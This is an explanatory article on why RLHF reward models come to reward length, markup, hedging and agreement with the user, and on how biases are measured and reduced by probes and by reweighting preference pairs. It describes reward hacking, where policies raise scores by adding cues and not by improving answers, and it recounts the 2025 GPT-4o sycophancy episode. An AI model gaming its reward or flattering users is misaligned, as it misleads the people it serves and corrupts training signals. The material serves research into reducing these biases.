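# Reweighting and counterfactual preference pairs for training reward models to ignore spurious cues

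## How reward models learn to reward length, format and agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers people helpfully. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a *reward model* to the comparisons. The reward model gives each answer to a prompt a score meant to represent how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers then train the language model, called the *policy*, to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

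A reward model learns whatever predicts which answer is preferred in its training comparisons. This includes *core quality*, meaning correctness, relevance and the other properties that should determine the score. The model may also learn a *spurious cue*, such as length, bullet points, flattery or agreement with the user, which was correlated with the preferred answer in the training data but should not affect the score. A policy can then raise its score by adding the cue without improving the answer, which is a case of *reward hacking*. Two kinds of remedy act on the comparisons. Reweighting gives some existing pairs more influence than others. Counterfactual preference pairs are new comparisons, made by rewriting an answer to change one chosen property while keeping the rest as close as possible to the original.

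### From comparisons to a score

A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on many models' answers. A user asks who the South African president is. One model replies only "Jacob Zuma." GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, says this was true as of its last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, which is more accurate but also longer, more hedged and more polite, and the label doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

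Most reward models fit such labels with the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The model sets the probability of the observed preference to

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the *margin*. Training minimizes the *Bradley-Terry loss*, $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, averaged over all pairs. A margin of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, a margin of 2 gives 0.13, and a margin of −2, where the model scores the rejected response higher, gives 2.13. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

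Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with a head that returns one number. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the internal representation of the answer and the head is linear, the score is $\theta^\top \phi(x,y)$ and the margin is $\theta^\top(\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l))$. Fitting the head is then logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues point out, and most of the theory below depends on this.

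Developers use the finished reward model in three ways. The cheapest is *best-of-N*: sample N answers, keep the one with the highest score, and leave the policy untouched. Another is to label fresh pairs for *direct preference optimization* (DPO). The policy writes several answers, the reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become a new preference pair. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs with a loss of the same logistic form, in which the score of an answer is $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. The third use is *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that repeatedly samples from the policy and updates it towards higher reward. Its target is

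$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where the second term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how heavily. The penalty is there because a policy far from its starting point is more likely to find answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

All of these procedures search for high scores. If bold type earns reward, adding bold type is far easier than getting more facts right.

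### The tilt in preference data

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how often always picking the longer answer would match the preference labels in three open datasets. If the labels favored neither longer nor shorter answers, this rule would be right half the time. It matched 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, where people compared long answers to questions, and 59.6% in a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes supply the labels. It matched 63.1% in RLCD, a synthetic dialogue set whose better and worse answers come from prompting a model to be helpful or unhelpful.

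These datasets favor longer answers only mildly, but the reward models trained on them favored length much more strongly. Within groups of eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD. The WebGPT reward model matched 61.5% of evaluation labels, less than six percentage points better than the length rule.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting as well as words in four other collections.

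| Dataset | Labels from | Mean words, preferred / rejected | Contains a list, preferred / rejected | Contains bold, preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | mixture | 167 / 140 | 15.0% / 10.8% | 2.4% / 1.7% |
| LMSYS-Arena | people | 192 / 160 | 38.8% / 31.7% | 7.6% / 4.5% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 42.8% / 16.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 34.5% / 27.9% | 3.2% / 2.6% |

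Preferred answers are 13% to 36% longer, but this doesn't show that anyone likes length for its own sake, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needed. There is better evidence that format itself affects GPT-4's choices. Zhang and colleagues took answers with a given pattern, removed the pattern without changing the rest of the text, and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs per pattern. Counting ties as half a win, it preferred the version with bold 89.5% of the time, the version with emoji 86.75% and the version with a list 75.75%. UltraFeedback's gaps are smaller, possibly because GPT-4 rates four named aspects of each answer, such as truthfulness, and the average decides the winner.

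A small number of biased pairs can teach a reward model to prefer a format. Zhang and colleagues started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and deleted every pair containing the pattern they were testing, either lists or bold text. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the pattern and the rejected answer was the same text without it. After one epoch of training from Llama-3-8B-it, the reward model trained on the clean data chose the list version 51% of the time. Adding 0.14% biased pairs, at most about a hundred, raised that to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. Zhang and colleagues read the 57.5% as proof that deleting the pattern does not remove the bias, but with 200 test pairs it is only about two standard errors above 50%.

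Deleting every list from the base data may limit how well the result generalizes, because it left no pairs that contradicted the injected ones. In an ordinary dataset, tens of thousands of lists appear across preferred and rejected responses, and a few hundred injected pairs would have to outweigh them.

The planted bias then passed into policies. It was stronger in those that kept sampling new answers during training, because they kept finding the rewarded formatting. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained with both kinds of injected pair to compare DPO on one fixed batch of 60,000 prompts with an iterative version that generated and scored new answers after every 20,000. After its first round, the iterative policy already used about as much bold and as many lists as the fixed-batch policy did after all 60,000, and its use of both kept rising. PPO also ended with more of both than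 fixed-batch DPO.

Agreement with the user is harder to measure than formatting. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

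OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but no pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

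OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. Each click rates a single answer, and OpenAI did not explain how it turned these ratings into reward. Still, it describes a familiar mechanism, in which raters sometimes prefer agreement and the policy is trained to please them.

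### Where the weight on a cue comes from

A reward model's input contains at least some trace of quality alongside the cue, yet training still puts weight on the cue. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) explain why for linear models in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They analyse DPO and note that ordinary reward-model training is the special case with $\beta = 1$ and a reference of zero.

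Describe each answer by one core feature and one cue, with weights $\theta_c$ and $\theta_s$. For each pair, let $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_s$ be the winner's value minus the loser's. The margin is $z = \theta_c \Delta_c + \theta_s \Delta_s$. At each training step, a pair moves the weights in the direction $(\Delta_c, \Delta_s)$ by an amount proportional to $1 - \sigma(\beta z)$, which is large for pairs the model gets wrong and small for pairs it already gets right with confidence. For small margins this is close to $\tfrac12 - \beta z/4$; the error stays below 0.02 while $\beta z$ lies between $-1$ and 1. Training settles where the average push is zero, which gives two equations:

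$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c^2]\,\theta_c + \mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s]\,\theta_s = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s]\,\theta_c + \mathbb{E}[\Delta_s^2]\,\theta_s = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s]$$

Solving for $\theta_s$ leaves two terms. The first, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias, grows with $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s]$, the average amount by which winners have more of the cue than losers. The second, which they call correlation leakage, depends on $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s]$, the tendency of the cue to go along with core quality. They prove that if either quantity is nonzero, the cue "generically" gets a nonzero weight.

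Numbers help here. Let both features have a second moment of 1, let the cross-moment $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s]$ be 0.3, let winners lead losers by 0.3 on core quality, and set $\beta = 1$. With $m$ for the mean cue difference,

$$\theta_s = \frac{2\,(m - 0.3 \times 0.3)}{1 - 0.3^2} = \frac{2\,(m - 0.09)}{0.91}.$$

| Mean cue difference $m$ | Cue weight | Core weight | A Bradley-Terry rater who would produce it |
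|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.24 | 0.53 | likes the cue at equal quality |
| 0.09 | 0 | 0.60 | ignores the cue |
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.66 | dislikes the cue at equal quality |

In this formula, a positive correlation between a cue and quality *lowers* the cue's weight, although the word "leakage" suggests that the cue would take some of the credit for quality. If better answers tend to be longer, winners should be somewhat longer than losers even when nobody cares about length. Here that expected difference is 0.09, and the reward model rewards length only where the actual difference is larger. Length balancing forces the mean difference to zero, so it can make the reward model penalize length.

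The same equations explain why a few injected pairs were enough to produce a bias in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the pairs differ in the cue by $d$, always in the winner's favour, and the other pairs don't differ in it. The mean cue difference is $fd$, its second moment is $fd^2$, and the cross-moment is zero. The cue weight is then $2fd/fd^2 = 2/d$, which does not depend on $f$. Injecting fewer pairs therefore leads to the same weight, but more slowly. This is consistent with their finding that, after a single epoch, the bias was larger when more pairs had been injected.

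### When the two terms cancel

The theorem holds "generically", which Moya and colleagues define as outside a set of measure zero. In the example, the exception is $m = 0.09$, and a value of $m$ drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling exactly that number.

Preference data do not arise that way, though. A rater who follows a Bradley-Terry model on core quality alone prefers one answer to another with probability $\sigma(w\,\Delta_c)$, where $\Delta_c$ is now the difference in core quality taken in a fixed order. For small margins, the winner's average lead on any feature is $w/2$ times that feature's cross-moment with core quality. The lead on core quality is therefore $w/2 \times 1 = 0.3$, so $w = 0.6$, and the lead on the cue is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. These leads are exactly at the exceptional point, where the two terms cancel, so the fit returns a core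 weight of 0.6 and a cue weight of zero.

This does not depend on the approximation. A logistic regression that contains the true model has its lowest expected loss at the true weights, however strongly the features correlate, provided no feature is an exact copy of another. The linearized result also does not require a Bradley-Terry rater. If the expected cue difference rises in proportion to the core difference, as it does for Gaussian features centred on zero, any rater who looks only at core quality produces $m = 0.09$ here.

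This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own premises. The paper assumes that changing the cue while holding core features fixed leaves human preferences unchanged, so its ground-truth weights on the cues are zero. If raters also follow a Bradley-Terry model, the data fall in the exceptional set, where the theorem implies no reliance on the cues. Moya and colleagues note that their theory does not require a Bradley-Terry rater and depends only on the statistics of the feature differences. That is correct, but the theorem then covers arbitrary means and moments without explaining why real data would depart from the values at which the effects cancel. They also write that a cue may well influence annotators and counts as spurious because it *should* not steer the policy. On that reading, the assumption describes ideal preferences, which real raters may violate, and the theorem can then explain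 reliance on the cues.

One of their simulations nearly tests the cancellation. The rater depends only on core features, the cues correlate with those features, and training runs for 15,000 steps on 10,000 pairs. The weight on the cues overshoots, then drifts down, and ends above the predicted value. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation. Unfinished training seems at least as likely, because the exact loss also has its minimum near zero cue weight in this setting. In the two-feature example with $m = 0.09$, following the linearized gradient from zero raises the cue weight to about 0.07, by which point the core weight is 0.38, and then brings the cue weight back to zero. Early in training the cue is a usable proxy for quality, so a run that stops early keeps some weight on it, as does a run with a strong penalty on large weights.

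### What produces a nonzero weight in practice

The simplest cause is that the raters themselves favor the cue. The first row of the table is what a rater with weights of 0.53 on quality and 0.24 on the cue would produce, and the reward model recovers those weights accurately, so the fitting is not at fault. GPT-4 shows this bias when it chooses between formatted and unformatted copies of the same text, and OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

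Imperfectly observed quality is a subtler cause of cue learning because it doesn't require a biased rater. In the earlier example where the rater ignores the cue, suppose the reward model observes core quality through noise as large as the signal, with the noisy feature rescaled to unit second moment and the setup otherwise unchanged. The core weight then falls from 0.60 to 0.40, and the cue weight rises from zero to 0.09. Length now carries information about quality that the model cannot get elsewhere, so using it improves predictions on the training distribution. Length stops being a reliable sign of quality once a policy starts to produce longer responses that aren't better.

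The training curves in Singhal and colleagues' study look like this case. They tracked the reward model's margin on each training pair over several epochs. On most pairs the margin stayed near zero, which suggests the model learned little from them. The large margins mostly followed the length rule, including those where the model scored the rejected response much higher.

Sometimes the data contain no comparison that separates the cue from quality. Moya and colleagues build a small reward-learning example in which only one comparison varies a particular core feature, and it changes the cue by the same amount. The loss therefore depends only on the sum of the weights on that feature and the cue. Gradient descent from zero splits that sum equally between them, even though the simulated rater ignores the cue. Their theorem does not cover this example, because it requires that no feature be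 an exact copy of another. Real data are seldom this extreme, but thorough answers are usually long, so pairs in which the shorter answer is the more thorough one may be scarce.

More data of the same kind helps with none of these problems. More labels from a biased rater, for example, only give a more precise estimate of that rater's bias. Moya and colleagues split the shortfall at deployment into two parts. The first is estimation error, which comes from the finite sample and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. The second is the gap between the best weights for the training distribution and the best weights for deployment, which extra training pairs do not reduce.

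They show this with a small neural network. A hidden quality variable determines the labels. The core features measure it with a noise scale of 1.0, and a shortcut feature measures it with a noise scale of 0.15. When they reversed the relation between cues and quality at test time, accuracy after standard training stayed near 25%, well below chance, even as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The test is severe because the shortcut measures quality with much less noise than the core features do.

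Relying on the cue does no harm while the cue's relation to quality stays the same. In the first row of the table, the cue accounts for 0.05 of the average margin of 0.21. If the relation reverses, so that winners have 0.20 less of the cue than losers, the average margin falls to 0.11. A reward model is almost certain to face this kind of shift, because training a policy on its rewards changes the answers it has to score.

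More data helps when the weight on the cue comes only from sampling error, as when the rater ignores the cue and the model observes quality fully. In that case, the estimated weight approaches zero as the number of pairs grows. Otherwise, the mix of comparisons has to change, for instance by adding pairs that differ in length and are labeled "equally good".

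## Measuring how much a cue changes the reward

Before changing the mix of comparisons, a developer needs to know which cues move the reward model's score, in which direction and by how much. The usual measurements are the correlation between score and cue, the accuracy when the cue favors the wrong answer, and the difference in score after a rewrite that alters only the cue. Results for the same cue can differ between these measurements, even in the sign of the bias.

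### Choosing the target

A good reward model should score a longer answer higher for any useful content it adds, but not for the extra words. For math questions, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Bias After Another* that length should make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed. They explicitly do not ask for the reward to be unrelated to length overall.

The two-feature example from the previous section shows why these targets differ. When the rater ignored length, the reward model gave quality a weight of 0.60 and length a weight of zero. If the two answers in each pair come in random order, this model's margin still correlates at 0.3 with the difference in length, because longer answers are better on average. A length weight of −0.18 would bring that correlation to zero, but the reward model would then give a lower score to the longer of two equally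 good answers.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) in effect aim for zero. They leave the reward model unchanged and correct its scores afterwards by subtracting the estimated average score for answers of the same length. They justify this by assuming that expected true quality is the same at every length. Where longer answers really are better, the subtraction also removes reward for quality. If the example's figures describe single answers as well as differences, the average score rises by 0.18 per unit of length, and the correction produces exactly the −0.18 penalty.

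For other cues, the right target depends on the case. Agreeing with the user is correct when the user is correct, and a numbered list is part of the task if the user asked for one. For hedging, Fein and colleagues want a direct correct answer to score at least as high as a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, then a direct wrong one. A developer therefore has to decide for each cue what must stay fixed while the cue varies.

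### Correlation between score and cue

Correlation is the easiest measurement because it needs only a set of scored answers and a count of the words or bullet points in each. The result depends on whether the calculation pools answers across prompts. A request for an essay draws longer answers than a request for the name of a capital city, and a reward model may score answers to the two prompts at different levels. These differences raise or lower a pooled correlation but don't affect best-of-N, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

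Fein and colleagues found that a correction can reduce the pooled correlation between score and length while slightly increasing the correlation within prompts. They applied Huang and colleagues' correction to five reward models, using 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval. The average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt figure rose from 0.10 to 0.116. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the within-prompt figure rose from 0.076 to 0.096, and for one model it rose from 0.03 to 0.146. The within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for choosing among answers to a single prompt.

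Even among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward still reflects any quality differences that accompany length. Separating the effects of length and quality requires pairs in which the better answer is already known.

### Accuracy when the cue favors the wrong answer

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives one example using the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. A sentence that correctly describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but only lowered its score to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

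Their benchmark, RM-Bench, makes this kind of comparison for about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, math and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote most of both kinds, so a reward model cannot do well just by recognizing which answer came from a stronger model. For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and human annotators checked the results. For code and math, they sampled repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect answer, using unit tests to check code and known solutions to check math. Each safety example pairs a helpful answer with a needless refusal, or a proper refusal with a harmful answer from an uncensored Llama model.

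Each answer then appears in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and lists. GPT-4o removes the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarizes that to make a concise one. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect answer gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are Easy, where the correct answer has the richer style; three are Normal, where the styles match; and three are Hard, where the incorrect answer has the richer style.

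A worked example shows the pattern that a style bias leaves. Suppose the correct answer's margin is 0.55 on average when styles match, each step up in style adds another 0.55, and the rest is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then picks the correct answer this often:

| Correct answer's style | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed, plain | Wrong answer detailed, Markdown |
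|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 71% | 50% | 29% |
| Detailed, plain | 86% | 71% | 50% |
| Detailed, Markdown | 95% | 86% | 71% |

Easy accuracy, the average below the diagonal, is 89%. Normal accuracy is 71% and Hard accuracy is 43%. Without the style term, every cell would be 71%. The overall average is 68%, only three points below that, so it shows almost none of the bias.

Real reward models score much like this. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained one from Gemma 2 9B on an open preference dataset. Its accuracy was 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average in Liu and colleagues' 2024 comparison, scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6%. Its accuracy on Hard was 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code.

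Hard accuracy is a poor target by itself, because a model can raise it by acquiring the opposite bias. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a DPO-trained model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, so it favored the plainer answer. The gap between Easy and Hard, together with Normal accuracy, is more informative, but it doesn't show whether closing the gap produces a better policy.

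The three styles also differ in more than one cue. The concise version drops content as well as words, and how much shorter it is varies a lot by domain. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the concise version and 351 in the detailed plain one, while correct code answers average 503 and 628. Incorrect detailed chat answers average 406 tokens, so a model that rewards length is at a disadvantage there even on the Normal split. RM-Bench can show that presentation outweighs correctness, but a narrower test is needed to tell whether length, detail or markup is responsible.

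### Transformations that should leave the ranking unchanged

A developer may not know which cues to look for. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, take pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and alter them in 28 ways that should leave the better answer better. Some of the changes follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrase or repeated translation into Spanish and back. The rest target code, math or safety. These are some of the results for one strong classifier of the time, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2:

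| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Put spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Put the correct answer above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% | 82% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both answers | 91% | 75% |
| Swap the format of the final answer in math | 95% | 73% |
| Add "# bad" to each line of the correct code and "# good" to each line of the wrong code | 93% | 22% |
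| Add "# bad" to each line of both programs | 93% | 93% |

Wu and colleagues measure ranking accuracy rather than raw reward because few edits preserve everything that should affect the reward. Quotation marks around an answer might justify a slightly lower score, but adding them to both answers should not change the order. However, ranking accuracy misses large shifts in reward that leave the order intact. Wu and colleagues found many such shifts and warn that they could destabilize reinforcement learning.

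The cue is clearest in the math result. In RewardBench's math pairs, every correct answer puts the final result in a LaTeX box, and every wrong answer puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered this model's score by 22 points, which means that much of its apparent skill in math came from the box. The swap did not lower the score of another reward model, InternLM2-20B. The paraphrase result is harder to interpret because Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases and may not have preserved the original meaning. Rankings between models also changed, and the classifier with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

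### Rewriting only the cue

The most direct measurement is to take one answer, change the cue and compare the two scores. For Markdown this is fairly easy. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, define the format gap as

$$\Delta(x) = r(x, y^{\text{md}}) - r(x, y^{\text{plain}}),$$

where the two answers have the same wording and only one has markup. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 Markdown answers and then remove the markup, used a pattern search to confirm that none was left, and checked 50 pairs by hand. Developers can also ask people to judge such pairs, to see whether the reward model favors the cue more than people do.

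The effects of length, sentiment and complexity are harder to measure, because changing these cues means writing new text. A language model that rewrites a response tends to correct spelling, tidy the layout and smooth the prose, even when told to change nothing else. The difference in reward between the original and the rewrite then includes the effect of those changes as well as the effect of the cue.

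Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrate this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points. They instead have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to start with a vowel again, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the difference is zero, as it should be.

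Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of answer $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. For an answer that starts with the attribute, the two estimates are

$$\text{single rewrite:}\quad r(x,y) - r(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

$$\text{RATE:}\quad r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)).$$

For an answer without the attribute the directions reverse, and averaging over all answers gives the overall effect.

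RATE's correction assumes that the score is a sum $a(w) + b(\xi)$, where $w$ is the attribute, $\xi$ is the set of features that the rewriter changes by accident, and $a$ may also depend on features it never touches. It also assumes that every rewrite draws new values of $\xi$ from the same distribution, whichever way it changes the attribute. The single-rewrite estimate still includes the $b$ term for the original's typos. In RATE, both answers have been through the rewriter, so their $b$ terms have the same average and cancel in expectation, leaving $a(1) - a(0)$. When Reber and colleagues added typos to a growing share of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

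The second assumption is harder to satisfy for length. One of Reber and colleagues' samples is a forum answer listing the advantages of solid-state drives, which the reward model ArmoRM scored at 0.134. A longer rewrite scored 0.174, and shortening that rewrite gave a version that scored 0.163. The apparent gain from length falls from 0.040 to about 0.01, so most of it came from something both rewrites share, possibly tidier formatting. But the shortened version also keeps an explanation that the original lacked, so its content differs from the original's. Changing a response's length also changes how much information it contains, and RATE will count the value of that information as an effect of length unless the rewriter holds the information fixed.

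On the reward models that Reber and colleagues tested, comparing the average scores of long and short answers gave much larger length effects than RATE did. They conclude that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of the simpler comparison. That seems too strong as a general claim. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, one of the models they tested, scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's Easy split and 43.3% on Hard. Both results can hold if much of the RM-Bench gap comes from markup or added detail, which would mean the model has a presentation bias that isn't mainly about length. RATE's estimates also suggest that a successor trained to reduce several of FsfairX's biases improved less on length than it first appeared to, and may have started to penalize complexity.

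### Biases in strong recent reward models

Fein and colleagues applied controlled tests to five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers curated 26 million preference pairs, partly to remove style biases. The Llama-based model in that series ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. The other two models are a Llama-based one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

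To measure the effect of length, they used GSM8K problems with correct answers averaging 171 words, incorrect answers averaging 184, and rewrites of the correct answers averaging 477. A reward model that meets their target prefers the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is the original or the longer rewrite.

| Reward model | Pooled score–length correlation, RewardBench 2 | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Verbose, after probe removal |
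|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the usual bias towards longer answers, while the four newer models are biased against them, even though their scores still rise with length across RewardBench 2. The two measurements use different data, so they don't strictly conflict. But a developer who saw only the positive correlations would probably have tried to reduce them, and so increased the penalty on verbose correct answers. Some of that penalty may come from the rewriting, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lengthened only the correct answers and may have introduced clumsy prose or mistakes. Rewriting the answers a second time, as RATE does, would help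 settle this.

The last column shows the effect of a repair that needs no retraining. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's final internal representations of verbose answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a unit vector $p$, called a probe. They then replaced each representation $h$ with $h - (p^\top h)\,p$ before computing the score. Accuracy on concise answers hardly changed for the four newer models, and three of them regained most of the accuracy they had lost on verbose ones. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about chance, so its 83.7% came from length rather than any ability to check the math. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. AllenAI-Llama-8B's pooled correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44, which would be a failure if the target were zero.

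Probe removal also worked well for hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and removing the corresponding probe brought the loss to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The models were still sensitive to hedging afterwards. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always favored the direct form of the correct answer. After the removal, it favored that form on 65.4% of the questions it had ranked correctly and 33.7% of those it had got wrong, which is closer to what a developer would want.

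The effect of other repairs depended on the model. The position of the correct option in a multiple-choice list affected every model's accuracy. On GSM8K questions, removal reduced the spread in accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but left Skywork-Llama-8B at 7.7. Removing the directions for stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. The probe evidently removed useful information from Skywork-Llama-8B, and half-strength removal avoided the drop.

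Fein and colleagues also report that rewards vary with how closely an answer matches the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten models, they measured how much more probability it assigned to an answer than the other nine did, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations average about 0.1 in absolute value and reach 0.37. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the measurement doesn't hold answer quality fixed. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that were relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which would also happen if that model assigned more probability to better answers.

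Reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user was hard to remove. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the models had ranked correctly without it. The models then scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, removing an agreement probe cut this harmful agreement from 36.5% to 16.0% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. But it also cut helpful agreement, in which a correct suggestion leads the model to correct a wrong ranking, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K, removing the probe raised harmful agreement from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowered helpful agreement from 96.3% to 27.6%.

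The probe captures both kinds of agreement, and a linear classifier trained on the models' representations distinguished them poorly. For a reward model to learn the difference, its training data needs prompts where the user is wrong and the preferred answer says so, alongside prompts where the user is right.

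## Reweighting the comparisons already collected

Most preference datasets already contain some pairs in which the cue points away from the label, such as pairs where the shorter answer won. The cheapest way to change the mix of comparisons is to give those pairs more influence. Reweighting multiplies the loss $\ell_j$ of each pair $j$ by a weight $\rho_j$, so training minimizes

$$L^{\rho} = \frac{\sum_j \rho_j\,\ell_j}{\sum_j \rho_j}.$$

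A weight of 0 drops a pair, and a weight of 2 has the same effect as including it twice. Reweighting requires no new answers or labels, but someone has to choose the weights.

### Balancing length

Suppose the longer answer won in 600 of 1,000 pairs. Giving each of those pairs a weight of 500/600 = 0.83, and each of the other 400 a weight of 500/400 = 1.25, makes both groups count as 500. Uneven weights have a cost, because the result then depends more heavily on fewer pairs. The usual measure of this cost is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an average of the same precision:

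$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \rho_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \rho_j^2}.$$

Here it is 960. A developer could also discard pairs at random from the larger group until the groups match, which wastes more data.

| Longer answer won | Weight if longer won | Weight if shorter won | Effective sample size | Pairs left after discarding instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 960 | 800 |
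| 900 of 1,000 | 0.56 | 5.00 | 360 | 200 |

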